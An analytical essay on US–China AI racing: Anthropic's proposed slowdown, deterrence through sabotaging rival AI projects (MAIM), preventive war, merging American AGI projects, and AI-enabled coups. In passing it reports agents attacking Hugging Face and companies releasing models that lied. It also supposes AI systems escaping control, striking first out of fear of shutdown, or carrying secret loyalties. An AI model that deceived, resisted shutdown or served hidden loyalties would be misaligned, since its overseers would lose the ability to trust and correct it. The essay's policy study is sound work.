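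The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes much of the proposed law but thinks even Anthropic's best practices are "woefully inadequate". He also reports that developers have not given evaluators all the access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, and thezvi asks how Amodei would find that out and whether he would support a pause that included everyone. The second question matters because Amodei opposes a pause partly because he fears authoritarian states and partly because he values AI's benefits, and if China paused too, only the first reason would disappear.

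Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, backed Trump's view that whoever wins AI wins. The state-run China Daily instead called the plan a coordinated move to "blunt China's AI advance", according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*, though it also favoured cooperation on risks that neither country can manage alone. Both reactions are partly right, because the plan would slow American developers and tighten controls on Chinese ones.

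Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, argues that Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI could escape human control but assuming, when he discusses China, that the same systems will obey their governments. This is not quite fair, because Amodei names loss of control as a risk for Chinese projects too, and fears military domination only if those projects keep control of their AI. Bauschard is more convincing when he warns that China could see an overwhelming American lead as a reason to act before it is too late.

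A commenter on StanislavKrym's post gives the best short defence of Anthropic's position. Suppose the company thinks AI has an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds it quickly, and a 60% chance if someone else does. Stopping alone would then make the world less safe, while a slowdown by everyone could make it safer. The reasoning is valid, but any developer that considers itself the careful one can use it to justify continuing. Amodei comes close to admitting this when he writes that a company has more influence over others' safety practices when it leads, but that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

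### What a state project might do differently

No developer had a lead of a year or more in 2026, so nobody has seen how a developer would use one. Companies with much smaller leads accepted delays of weeks for safety, often after something had gone wrong. These delays show more restraint than a pure race to the bottom would produce, but they are much shorter than the year or two Amodei wants.

A government project would not need to keep customers or sell shares. If it controlled all the leading American developers, it could also slow them down together and use the whole lead over China for safety work. But its leaders would fear for the country's survival rather than for revenue, and might be even less willing than company executives to accept a month's delay.

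The people running a classified project might also find it easier to hide mistakes. Hugging Face was free to tell the public about the July attack, and METR was free to publish its findings. A classified project could bar its evaluators from publishing anything, and a victim might never learn who had attacked it.

The Manhattan Project's physicists had to consider whether their own weapon might get out of control. In 1942 Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe calculated that this was extremely unlikely, so the work continued. The physicists could answer this question with known laws and a few weeks of arithmetic, but AI developers have no comparable way to calculate what a system will do once it is powerful enough to resist correction.

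## How rivals might respond to a leader

The sixth claim in the case for racing is that rivals will not attack or sabotage the leader while it is still building AGI. An open attack on a nuclear power's data centres is unlikely. Spying and covert sabotage are much more likely, and the risk of war would rise if a rival believed the leader was months away from a decisive strategic advantage.

### The security dilemma

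In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself make another less safe. The other state then arms itself too, and both can end up in more danger, even if neither meant to attack. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and outsiders cannot tell which one a state is preparing for. AI may meet both conditions. A state can use a data centre to look for software flaws to repair or to exploit, and a satellite photograph will not show which it is doing.

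Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is also harder to count than planes or missiles. Two governments could look at the same evidence and each conclude that it would win a war. One of them might enter a crisis without knowing that the other had broken into its computers.

A leader's good intentions do little to reassure a rival, because the rival cannot verify them and the leader's next government may not share them. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* illustrates this by reversing the roles of the United States and China. If Beijing had overtaken the American developers and was close to having AI that improves itself, few officials in Washington would be satisfied with a promise that China would use it peacefully.

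### From spying to war

A frightened rival would probably start by developing its own AI faster. China could pool its chips in a state project, which it has not yet done, and spend less time on safety tests. It might also automate more of its armed forces. Rendall and colleagues worry that a nuclear power losing ground could let AI take part in launch decisions. The Soviet Union set a precedent with its "dead hand" system, designed to retaliate even if an attack had killed the country's leaders.

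A rival's next step is espionage, and if good security prevents it, the rival has more reason to use force. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) warn that countries with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might prefer war if they lost hope of stealing or disrupting their rivals' work.

A rival could also corrupt a training run, damage a data centre's power supply or interfere with the chip supply. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and China claims the island as its territory. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make a crisis there more likely to turn into a war.

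Aschenbrenner's estimates suggest roughly how much a blockade of Taiwan might slow American developers. He attributes half of the yearly growth in effective compute to more computing power and half to better algorithms. If American developers got no new chips for a year, they would lose about six months of ordinary progress, which is close to their whole measured lead. This assumes that China's developers lose nothing, although they use Taiwanese-made chips too. But American export controls reduce what China would lose, which weakens one of its reasons to leave Taiwan alone.

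A blockade would be a poor way to stop an intelligence explosion that had already begun, because the leader could keep using the chips it had. A rival that expected to fall hopelessly behind within months would have to attack the data centres, by hacking or with missiles.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, wants to use the threat of sabotage to keep the peace. He proposed this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They call the idea "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction that is supposed to keep nuclear powers from attacking each other.

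One argument considers a state whose rival is about to build superintelligence. If the rival loses control of its system, the state is in danger, and if the rival keeps control, it may use the system to dominate everyone else. Either way, the state has reason to disable the project before it is finished. If every great power can disable the others' projects and all of them know it, none gains by trying to dominate.

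Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe how a state would escalate its threats, starting with spying and covert sabotage, then moving to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres, and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Each step gives the other side a chance to back down. They also want governments to say in advance what they would not tolerate, allow inspections, and avoid protecting their data centres so heavily that rivals panic. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is one part of a wider strategy that includes keeping dangerous AI from terrorists and staying competitive.

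Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note in favour of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) that both sides slow down under it, whereas a racer wants to slow its rival down while going faster itself.

The proposal has to meet four conditions:

1. Each side can see how far the other has got.
2. Both recognise the same red line, a step that would provoke sabotage.
3. Sabotage works well enough to make crossing the line pointless.
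4. An act of sabotage does not grow into a general war.

### Seeing the red line

Nuclear deterrence has a clear red line because radar and satellites can detect missiles in flight. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, point out that AI development has no such line. A state could hide its data centres or spread training over many sites, and even if it worked in the open, a rival might misjudge what its systems could do. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) also argues that reliable observation is harder than supporters of deterrence by sabotage admit. OpenAI took a week to discover that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face, and a foreign intelligence service would usually know less than the developer.

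According to IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, China would probably follow American projects closely, and American security probably couldn't prevent this. But many influential people in China doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence, so Beijing might not feel threatened by what it learns.

Rivals can also monitor a project well only if its security is imperfect. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) explains that a project must be secure enough to keep its models from terrorists and criminals, but open enough for rival states to watch and sabotage it. This is roughly SL3 on RAND's security scale, about where the leading American companies are now. Efforts to reach SL5 would make theft harder but also make MAIM less workable.

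Hendrycks suggests drawing a red line at fully automated AI research by thousands of AI systems. In *Refining MAIM*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), David Abecassis objects that this is far too late. Some people think such a system could improve itself within days or weeks, which would leave no time to notice and respond. Developers could also approach the line in small steps, each too minor to justify an attack. AI already helps to build its successors, and it would be hard to identify when a rival should have objected.

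Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, in most forecasts, going from automated research to superintelligence takes months or years. They add that deterrence can work without a precise threshold. The United States has never said exactly how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, and nobody has tested that threshold by shutting down the country's power grid.

The example of a nationwide blackout is less helpful than it looks, because everyone would notice one. The threshold can be vague when the forbidden act is obvious, but with automated research, a government might not know that anything had happened.

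Inspections could help, and Hendrycks and Khoja expect the threat of sabotage to persuade states to accept them. Abecassis calls this circular because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat, but needs a believable threat to get the inspections. He would set the limit much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in data centres. These activities are easier to see, but banning them would also delay many harmless uses of AI.

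### Whether sabotage would deter anyone

Abecassis thinks sabotage would usually delay a project rather than make it fail. Developers track a model's performance during training and can go back to a saved copy if something goes wrong. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of the uranium centrifuges it could have reached. In the policy exercises Abecassis has taken part in, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, but both kept making progress. He acknowledges that this is a small sample.

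Delaying the leader might still be enough, since a seven-month delay would eliminate a seven-month lead if it did not also delay the follower. Sabotage by both sides, as in the exercises, would slow everyone down and leave the gap about the same.

The harder problem is to make a state give up before anyone sabotages it. In a 2025 commentary, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND observed that stopping a project costs about as much as having a rival destroy it, since the state loses its project either way. Let G be the gain from success, p the chance that sabotage stops the project, and K any punishment beyond the loss of the project. A state that weighs only these should try if (1 − p) × G is greater than p × K, so deterrence needs

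p > G / (G + K)

If there is no punishment, even sabotage that works 99% of the time deters nobody. If the prize is worth ten times the punishment, sabotage has to work more than 91% of the time to deter a leader, and if the two are equal, more than half the time. Cautious leaders might be deterred by less reliable sabotage. But a state that expects superintelligence to bring world domination will value the prize very highly, so its rivals would have to threaten something much worse than the loss of some data centres. Abecassis warns that such a threat is more dangerous than just promising to make the project fail.

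Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful without stopping a determined rival. The rival would have to spend money on protection, leaving less for research, and might choose slower and safer methods to avoid provoking an attack. If it ignored every warning, others would at least know what it intended. This is a reasonable case for making threats clear, but it is a much weaker claim than saying that no state would bid for dominance.

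### Keeping a strike limited

Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. A smaller attack might still provoke a nuclear response. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear policy review allowed for a nuclear response even to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might therefore prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war.

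The RAND commentary warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other with near-paranoia and could easily misread it. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that any race to superintelligence creates this danger, and that agreed warnings and inspections would reduce it. They also reject the commentary's description of threats of sabotage as "unilateral and coercive", arguing that the state seeking total dominance is the aggressor and a rival that sabotages it is acting in self-defence.

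Hendrycks and Khoja are right that the fear would exist without MAIM. But a government that adopts MAIM also has to prepare for sabotage, practise it and treat it as a normal response to research, which would make an early or mistaken attack easier to order. Saboteurs might also be hard to identify. Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM does not need attribution, because the fear of sabotage is enough to deter. But after an attack, the victim will want to know whom to punish, and it could blame the wrong country.

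Better defences could make the balance between rivals more dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if AI made data centres very hard to hack or infiltrate, missile strikes would be the only way left to threaten them.

Hendrycks and his co-authors are persuasive about the motive, since a great power that believed it was about to lose everything would surely act. They are less convincing when they argue that the result would be a stable peace. Repeated covert sabotage that slows both sides and sometimes causes a crisis seems more likely. Washington might also refuse to accept such an arrangement. Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative in which the United States would protect and conceal its projects and promise massive retaliation for any attack. This would keep an American victory possible, and they don't think it is obviously riskier than MAIM without clear red lines.

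### Would anyone start a war?

In a preventive attack, a state uses force to stop a rival from gaining an advantage. This makes sense only if its leaders believe that AGI will transform the balance of power, that the rival will use it against them, that they have little time left to act, that an attack would work, and that war would be less bad than waiting.

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper, Burdette and Demelash (2025) built a framework of the variables that push states towards preventive war, considered three ways one might happen over AGI, and concluded that the probability is low. RAND researchers including Burdette later examined six ways AI could cause a major war and concluded that it probably won't.

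Rendall and colleagues doubt, for several reasons, that the conditions would all hold at once. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and many political leaders will dismiss it as science fiction. A cyberattack might not stop the leading country's programme. Bombing its data centres would mean going to war with a nuclear power over something that looks like ordinary commercial research.

War over AI is less likely partly because leaders doubt that AI will become very powerful, and that doubt may not last. In *Import AI 430*, Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, answers the question of whether the race makes war more likely with "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI". Clark sees a dilemma for government advisers, because explaining how powerful AI may become could make leaders more willing to fight over it, but few advisers would want to keep leaders uninformed.

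Burdette and Demelash also find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. This is plausible because a leader that already has AGI would know what it can do and could use it in the attack. The finding is awkward for supporters of racing, some of whom want the leader to stop every other country from building dangerous systems. The United States might avoid a Chinese attack but then have to decide whether to start a war to keep its monopoly.

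History gives some support to both sides. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist Dale Copeland, who argues in *The Origins of Major War* (2000) that fear of decline has often led states to fight. In 1914 German generals worried that Russia's army would be too strong for them by 1917, though historians disagree about how much this fear contributed to the war. In 1941 the United States cut off Japan's oil. Japan's navy had less than two years of reserves, and its government chose to attack a far stronger country before the oil ran out. Chips are less vital than oil, but export controls could also lead a government to conclude that its position will only get worse.

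States have been more cautious about nuclear programmes. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, when Iraq had no bomb to retaliate with. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites in 1963 and 1964, but President Johnson decided against it, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. The Israeli raid supports Abecassis's doubts about sabotage, because Iraq responded with a larger, secret programme that inspectors uncovered only after the Gulf War of 1991.

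No state has launched a preventive war against a country that already had nuclear weapons. But leaders have taken nuclear risks to avoid a sudden loss, as President Kennedy did when he blockaded Cuba in 1962 to get Soviet missiles removed. Rendall and colleagues think a state might accept such a risk again, especially if it could see that its rival's AI was in an intelligence explosion. Burdette and Demelash's reassurance is therefore most convincing while progress is gradual, and supporters of racing who expect decisive power within months should find it the least convincing.

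### The triple risk

Rendall and colleagues identify three dangers in a race to superintelligence. The United States could lose the race or provoke a war that turns nuclear, dangers familiar from earlier arms races. The third, that AI escapes human control, is new. A race makes it worse partly by encouraging secrecy and making it harder for the two countries to work together on safety.

They also describe a security dilemma between people and AI. People might fear that an advanced system would soon be too strong to stop, while the system might expect them to shut it down. Each would then have a reason to act first, even if both would rather cooperate.

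Rendall and colleagues dispute the objection that superintelligence is too far off or too hard to imagine to plan for. They answer that people could not conceive of viruses before modern medicine, yet biological warfare became a real danger. They also reply to Aschenbrenner, who hoped that an American lead would let Washington negotiate international rules from a position of strength. His plan assumes that China would not attack first and would later accept the rules or be defeated with tolerable losses. It also assumes that an American government would want such rules, and Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration does.

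In "Racing Toward Clarity", her chapter in the Perry World House volume, Sarah Kreps argues that accelerating AGI development could make relations between states more stable. In a shorter race, states would spend less time guessing who is ahead. But there would also be less time to make the systems safe, and a rival that learned for certain that it was losing might become more dangerous.

Rendall and colleagues are cautious about a global ban. Countries might refuse the inspections it would need, and better algorithms would eventually let people build superintelligence on ordinary hardware. They put more hope in cooperation on safety research, which could succeed even if other forms of cooperation fail. They want Chinese experts included in the existing international forums on AI safety, and they want any country that learns how to align AI to share the method, since no state gains if its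 rival loses control of its AI. The United States shared safety technology in a similar way during the Cold War, when it told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

Unlike a lock on a bomb, a method that makes AI more obedient can also make it more useful, including to an army, so sharing safety research could help a rival catch up. That risk may be worth accepting if loss of control is the greater danger, as Rendall and colleagues believe. Their argument is less useful to a government that already faces a rival determined to race.

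### A less provocative lead

Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields, so that no single moment gives one country control over the rest. He therefore wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He also wants the United States to watch Chinese progress closely, avoid falling far behind, and make its computers, infrastructure and public services better able to withstand AI attacks and accidents. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise puts resilience ahead of winning the race or slowing it down.

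Mazarr would protect data centres by hiding, dispersing and reinforcing them, while Hendrycks and Khoja want to avoid protection that looks like a drastic escalation. The better choice depends on what the rival believes. A rival that expects gradual progress has less to gain from attacking well-protected data centres. But if it thinks the leader is about to make a bid for dominance, the same protection looks like preparation for that bid, and the rival may strike before the work is finished. A leader that wants to protect its projects would do better to start early, while few people think superintelligence is close, and to explain publicly what the protection is for.

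Rivals will probably respond more to how a leader uses its AI than to how the leader guards it. A nuclear-armed rival has most to fear from work that threatens its ability to retaliate, such as tracking its submarines or breaking into its command systems. The leader could refrain from that work and still use AI for medicine, industry and its own defence. The rival would have trouble verifying this restraint, so the leader would have to show it through things the rival can observe, such as how many missile interceptors the leader builds.

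The leader could also stop promising to dominate. Trump's talk of winning gives Chinese officials who want a faster programme an argument to use, and the United States could drop such language without giving up any research or computing power.

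## One merged project or several

If the United States merged its leading AI companies into a single AGI project, China would almost certainly see it as more than ordinary commerce. Supporters of such a merger, also called centralisation, hope it would end the race among American companies, lengthen the lead over China and make the models harder to steal. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024, updated March 2025), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson say they think a merger would probably reduce racing at home, but could either help or hurt in the race with China and in preventing theft.

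A government could merge the existing projects or shut down all but the leading one. Hadshar and Davidson use "Western" to mean mostly American, since Google DeepMind has most of its data centres in the United States.

### Racing at home

If the US had only one project, its developers would not have to cut safety tests short for fear that another American company would release a model first. Hadshar and Davidson expect this benefit to be smaller than it looks, because teams inside the project might still race each other and the government could instead restrain separate companies through regulation. Competition can also make companies more careful. It gives them reason to look for faults in each other's models, publish safety research that makes them look responsible, and build safer products if customers want them and can tell the difference.

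Customers have not pushed very hard for honest models so far. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Should there be just one western AGI project?* noted that several companies had released models that blatantly lied, and that many people, including the commenter, used them anyway because they were more capable. One of the two authors agreed that this was a bad sign, but doubted a typical government-led project would do much better. He still thought two projects were probably better than either one or six.

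Events in 2026 provide evidence for both keeping several projects and merging them into one. OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise to give outside evaluators access, but Anthropic made its commitment to pause depend on having a significant lead.

### What pooling the chips would gain

Hadshar and Davidson accept that speeding up now could reduce racing, because a longer lead over China could give the United States time to slow down later. A merged project would gain speed mainly by having more chips.

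Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that in December 2025 OpenAI was using computing power equal to about 1.7 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. Google DeepMind had the use of about 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million, all with wide margins of error. Together they had about 6.1 million, or 3.5 times as much as OpenAI alone. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, that is worth

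12 × log₁₀(3.5) ≈ 6.5 months of progress

This would almost double a seven-month lead, but it is a one-time gain. A merger that disrupted research for half a year would cancel nearly all of it. Even after a smooth merger, the gain would disappear in less than three years if bureaucracy made the project a fifth slower than the companies had been.

The government would also have to obtain the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs, and five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own 71% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. A merged project would need to take over the developers' rental contracts or make its own deals with the owners. It would also have to decide what to do about customers, who used roughly half of OpenAI's computing power in 2025.

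A project with wartime levels of funding could be much larger. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, consider one that spends the same share of national income as the Apollo programme did at its peak, which would be about $244 billion a year. They estimate that it could have the equivalent of 27 million H100s by the end of 2027. That would be enough for a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations, about 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 needed. They do not recommend or predict such a project.

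27 million chips is more than four times what the five developers had in December 2025, and more than the roughly 20 million sold worldwide by then, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. The number is still plausible, because OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. If the five developers' total only triples each year, it will pass 27 million by mid-2027 without any government project. The chips may well exist by then, and a merger would mainly change who controls them. Berg and Ho thought pooling alone would give the largest project four to five times as much computing power, a little more than the 3.5 times that the later data imply.

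Berg and Ho's estimate of the electricity needed looks too low. They calculate that 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts, somewhat more than New York City uses on average. In December 2025, OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts for 1.7 million H100-equivalents. At that rate, 27 million would need 29 gigawatts, or about 15 if chips became 40% more efficient each year for two years, as Berg and Ho assume. A project could spread its chips over several sites, but finding 15 gigawatts by the end of 2027 would be much harder than finding 7.4. Berg and Ho also warn that a war over Taiwan could interrupt the supply of chips, and that very large training runs require smaller trial runs first, which take time regardless of budget.

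### If China merges too

The gain from pooling depends on China not doing the same. If mergers tripled the computing power of the largest project on each side, the ratio between them, and so the lead, would stay the same. An American merger would give Beijing a strong reason to pool its own developers' chips. Hadshar and Davidson add that China might merge its developers more quickly, which would shrink the American lead. China might also try to slow the American project down, for example by blockading Taiwan.

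Even if the lead did grow, a president who had justified the merger by the need to beat China would find it hard to use any of that lead to pause development.

Commenters also disagree about whether large merged projects are fast. The Manhattan Project was, but one commenter on the LessWrong version points out that hardly anyone in the West had been working on a bomb before, so there was little existing work to merge. The commenter thinks nuclear fusion is a better example, because one reactor design got most of the government money for decades and crowded out others that might have been better. Another commenter replies that fusion was probably slow because the magnets and electronics it needed did not exist yet. Neither case is close to AI, but AGI is like fusion in that nobody knows for certain which methods will work, and separate companies can try different ones.

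Someone who mainly fears losing control of AI might welcome a slow project, since it would leave more time for safety research. The slower pace helps only if China does not overtake the project.

### Fewer doors, bigger prize

An organisation's attack surface is everything an attacker could use to get in. Merging several companies leaves fewer computer systems to defend, but some of the attack surface depends on the number of people and buildings. One author gives an example in which the government, to beat China, replaces three laboratories of 100 employees each with a single project of 1,000 people. The merged project has one security system instead of three, but more than three times as many people a spy could bribe.

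A thief who wants a frontier model needs to rob only one company, so the least secure one matters most. A commenter supposes that a thief has a 50% chance of success against a merged project. Against three separate companies, the thief has to divide the effort and has a 33% chance at each, but the chance of succeeding at least once is

1 − 0.67³ ≈ 70%

Three separate companies would be as safe as the merged project only if the thief had about a 21% chance of success at each one. This assumes that the attempts are independent and that the companies' models are equally valuable. If one company is well ahead, its security matters more than the average across the three.

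Hadshar and Davidson reply that a merger would make theft harder but would also make China try harder to steal, and probably sooner. Another commenter objects that a model of a given ability is worth the same to a thief whoever built it. They answer that China would see the merger itself as a sign that the US considered AGI decisive and meant to dominate. They therefore expect a merger to do more to stop terrorists and weaker states than China, because those groups would face better defences without much more reason to attack.

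They also think the government could protect several companies. One of them expected that it could provide SL4 security, and perhaps SL5, for two to five projects. That may be optimistic about SL5, but if the government could design a secure site for itself, it could probably design one for a company.

*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) argues for deeper government involvement on the grounds that all the frontier laboratories are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning that the Chinese Communist Party has access to them. If so, a merged project that hired the same researchers would hire some of the spies too, and could give them access to every company's methods instead of just one company's.

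### A tentative verdict against merging

Hadshar and Davidson conclude that merging is "probably net bad", mainly because it would concentrate power. No rival company would have both the expertise and the motive to expose wrongdoing by the project, people outside it would have less access to advanced AI, and the project would work more closely with the president than several companies could. They have seen no plan with checks strong enough to bind such a project once it became very powerful. *AI centralization and the One Ring* similarly argues that several projects could relieve much of the worry about a single dominant one.

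They hold this view with low confidence, and say that nobody should be very confident that a merger would be good. They could be wrong if regulation fails to restrain competing companies, if only a merged project can be secure enough, or if China cannot speed up much in response. Their verdict also depends on how they rank the dangers. They put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, and have not calculated how this risk compares with the danger of concentrated power. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI at 50% could accept all their other arguments and still want a merger, if merging made losing control much less likely.

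Hadshar and Davidson doubt that a merger is coming anyway, a prediction some people use to argue for an early, well-designed one. Rising training costs will probably reduce the number of developers, but if AGI brings in more than twice what it costs to train, a second project can pay for itself. The government can also get what it needs through contracts, as it does with weapons makers. To stop one company from pulling far ahead, Hadshar and Davidson suggest making the leader sell its competitors any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, competitors would stay within about a year of ordinary progress of the leader.

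### Each project as another gamble

The best case for merging came from a commenter on the LessWrong version, who compared each AGI project to drawing a ball from Bostrom's urn, since any project might produce a misaligned system. If attackers have the advantage over defenders, one such system could be enough to cause a catastrophe, even if another company had built an aligned system three months earlier. The safest course would then be to run as few projects as possible and check each one carefully.

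Suppose that each project carries a 3% risk of disaster. One project then carries 3%, while five independent projects carry

1 − 0.97⁵ ≈ 14%

The result changes a lot if the projects are not independent or if the risk of each depends on how many there are.

| Projects | Risk per project | Chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|---|
| One | 3% | 3% |
| Five, independent | 3% | 14% |
| Five, with half of the risk coming from methods they share | 3% | 9% |
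| Five, independent, racing and cutting corners | 5% | 23% |
| Five, independent, with strong regulation and mutual scrutiny | 1% | 5% |
| Five, with the same regulation and scrutiny, and half of the risk shared | 1% | 3% |

Shared methods lower the total risk because a flaw in them makes the projects fail together. American developers hire from each other and train their models in similar ways, so their projects are unlikely to be fully independent. Scrutiny and regulation lower each project's risk, while racing raises it. The last row shows that five well-regulated projects could be about as safe as one, but only if scrutiny and regulation removed two-thirds of each project's risk, which would be difficult.

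The merged project's own risk might not stay at 3% either. It would have no American competitors looking for its mistakes, and it might be rushing to beat China. If its risk rose above 14%, five independent projects at 3% each would be safer. The merged project would also train many models, each of which could go wrong, so a merger helps most if the project can stop training new ones. Another commenter thinks it could, because there would be fewer people to persuade than in five separate companies.

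One author replies that a single good project can also make the others safer. A careful company might find a way to align AI and share it, or prove that ordinary training produces systems that seek power, which would make every other developer more cautious. He would rather have five projects, two of which had solved alignment, than one project with a two-in-five chance of solving it. He expects the benefit from good projects to outweigh the harm from bad ones for the next few years, but thinks the commenter could be right once AI can design weapons capable of ending the world. The commenter doubts that companies would give away such valuable secrets.

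Regulators could limit the number of draws without a merger by requiring every company to get approval before it trains a much more capable model. The commenter considers this effectively centralisation, but Hadshar and Davidson disagree because several companies would still have advanced AI and no single organisation would control all of it.

### Four ways to organise the work

There are other options besides a government monopoly and the present competition. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes that private companies build AGI under government rules, with shares that people and governments worldwide can buy. One author of the Forethought analysis suggests a single project that does only pretraining and safety tests, with more than five companies adapting its model and selling the results.

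| Form | Who owns it | Who decides | Who can stop it | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nationalised project | The government | The president and the managers he appoints | The president, or Congress and the courts if they know enough about it | No other Western project can take over, and secrecy may hide the failure |
| Public-private consortium | The companies, perhaps with a government stake | A joint board of companies and officials | The government, or any partner with a veto | The partners can go back to separate work if they have kept their own staff and chips |
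| Regulated private companies (open global investment) | Shareholders around the world | Each company's board and chief executive, within the law | The host government, or shareholders with enough votes | Other companies carry on, though one company's accident can still harm everyone |
| Shared pretraining project | The government or a consortium | Its managers for the basic model, the companies for their products | The government for the basic model, each company for its own products | Every company's products inherit a fault in the basic model |

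Bostrom's model is the closest to what exists now, and Anthropic's recent share sale brought the industry a little closer to it. He takes no position on whether there should be one company or several. Under his model, the government could still block a product or halt development, but it would promise not to nationalise the companies or force foreign shareholders to sell. To make the promise believable, companies could keep some data centres abroad. They could even install switches that let a group of countries jointly shut down the data centres in America.

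He hopes that rivals who own part of the winner will have less reason to race against it or sabotage it. This might work on wealthy individuals, but he concedes that it would not make China give up its own projects today. A Chinese shareholding would be worth little in a crisis if Washington stopped the company from selling its best AI abroad. An American president also seems very unlikely to let foreign governments switch off data centres that the armed forces rely on.

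Bostrom also argues that his model is fairer than nationalisation, which would shut out the 95.8% of people who are not American. The Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 to 1, is about 0.96 for a project owned equally by all Americans and only them, and perhaps 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide share ownership. This is a fair point about profits but a weaker one about control. In his illustration, some shares carry 1,000 votes and others carry one. If founders held 1% of all shares, each with 1,000 votes, and everyone else held ordinary shares, the founders would have 91% of the votes. Bostrom says that votes should ideally be spread widely too, but founders have little reason to agree to that.

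A consortium would give the government more direct influence, though the government may not need a seat on the board to have that influence. Bostrom points out that the US government already has a great deal of control over weapons makers such as Lockheed Martin without owning them. It is their main customer, decides who gets security clearance, and stations officials in their factories.

The shared pretraining project is the most interesting compromise, because it would end the domestic race to train ever larger base models but keep competition between products. The law would ban the project from selling services, lobbying or using its AI to influence the public. Its proposer admits that nobody has shown these limits would hold. The companies could also keep racing in later stages of training, when models learn to use tools and work on their own. If the companies received the weights instead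 of using the model on the project's computers, thieves could again try to steal the weights from several places.

A merger would be easier to make than to undo. If regulation fails, the government can still merge the companies later. But if a merged project goes wrong, few organisations outside it will have the staff, chips and recent experience to start a competitor. Waiting has a drawback if a merger turns out to be necessary, mainly because secure data centres take years to build, but the government can start building those now and let separate companies use them.

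## How control of the leading system could become control of the state

Rulers have always depended on people who can refuse to obey them. In August 1991, when hardliners tried to take over the Soviet government, officers of the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. In December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. A commander later testified that Yoon had told him to drag the members out, but the troops did not, and within hours 190 members voted to end martial law.

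AGI and capable robots could remove this check by replacing the soldiers, officials and workers whom a ruler would otherwise have to persuade. Suppose each person a plot needs has an independent 5% chance of refusing or warning somebody. A plot that needs 100 people then has a 0.6% chance of going ahead (0.95¹⁰⁰), while one that needs three people and uses AI for everything else has an 86% chance.

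Like human soldiers, AI systems might refuse unlawful orders. But copies of one model share the same training, so they would probably all refuse or all obey. If the developer trained the model to reject unlawful orders, this check on power could become stronger than it has ever been. If the developer left out that training, a whole army could lose the check at once.

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power in an established democracy. It describes three ways to do this: replacing people with AI that is openly loyal to a leader, building secret loyalties into AI that others trust, and keeping exclusive access to the most capable systems.

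### A workforce that obeys one person

A head of government is best placed to build an AI workforce loyal to himself, because he can lawfully order the armed forces and ministries to adopt AI. He could then have those AI systems put his orders above the law. Generals and ministers could do the same within their own organisations, while a company's leaders would first need the government to give them military or ministry work.

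The plotters might be able to seize power with a few autonomous units, without replacing everyone. Some past coups succeeded with a small force that held the capital while the rest of the army stayed in barracks.

A single AGI project makes it easier to turn control of the leading system into control of the state, because one decision about whom the AI obeys could apply to the army, the police and the tax office at once. If these bodies bought their AI from different companies, a president who wanted to control all three would need every company to cooperate. Davidson and colleagues therefore want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

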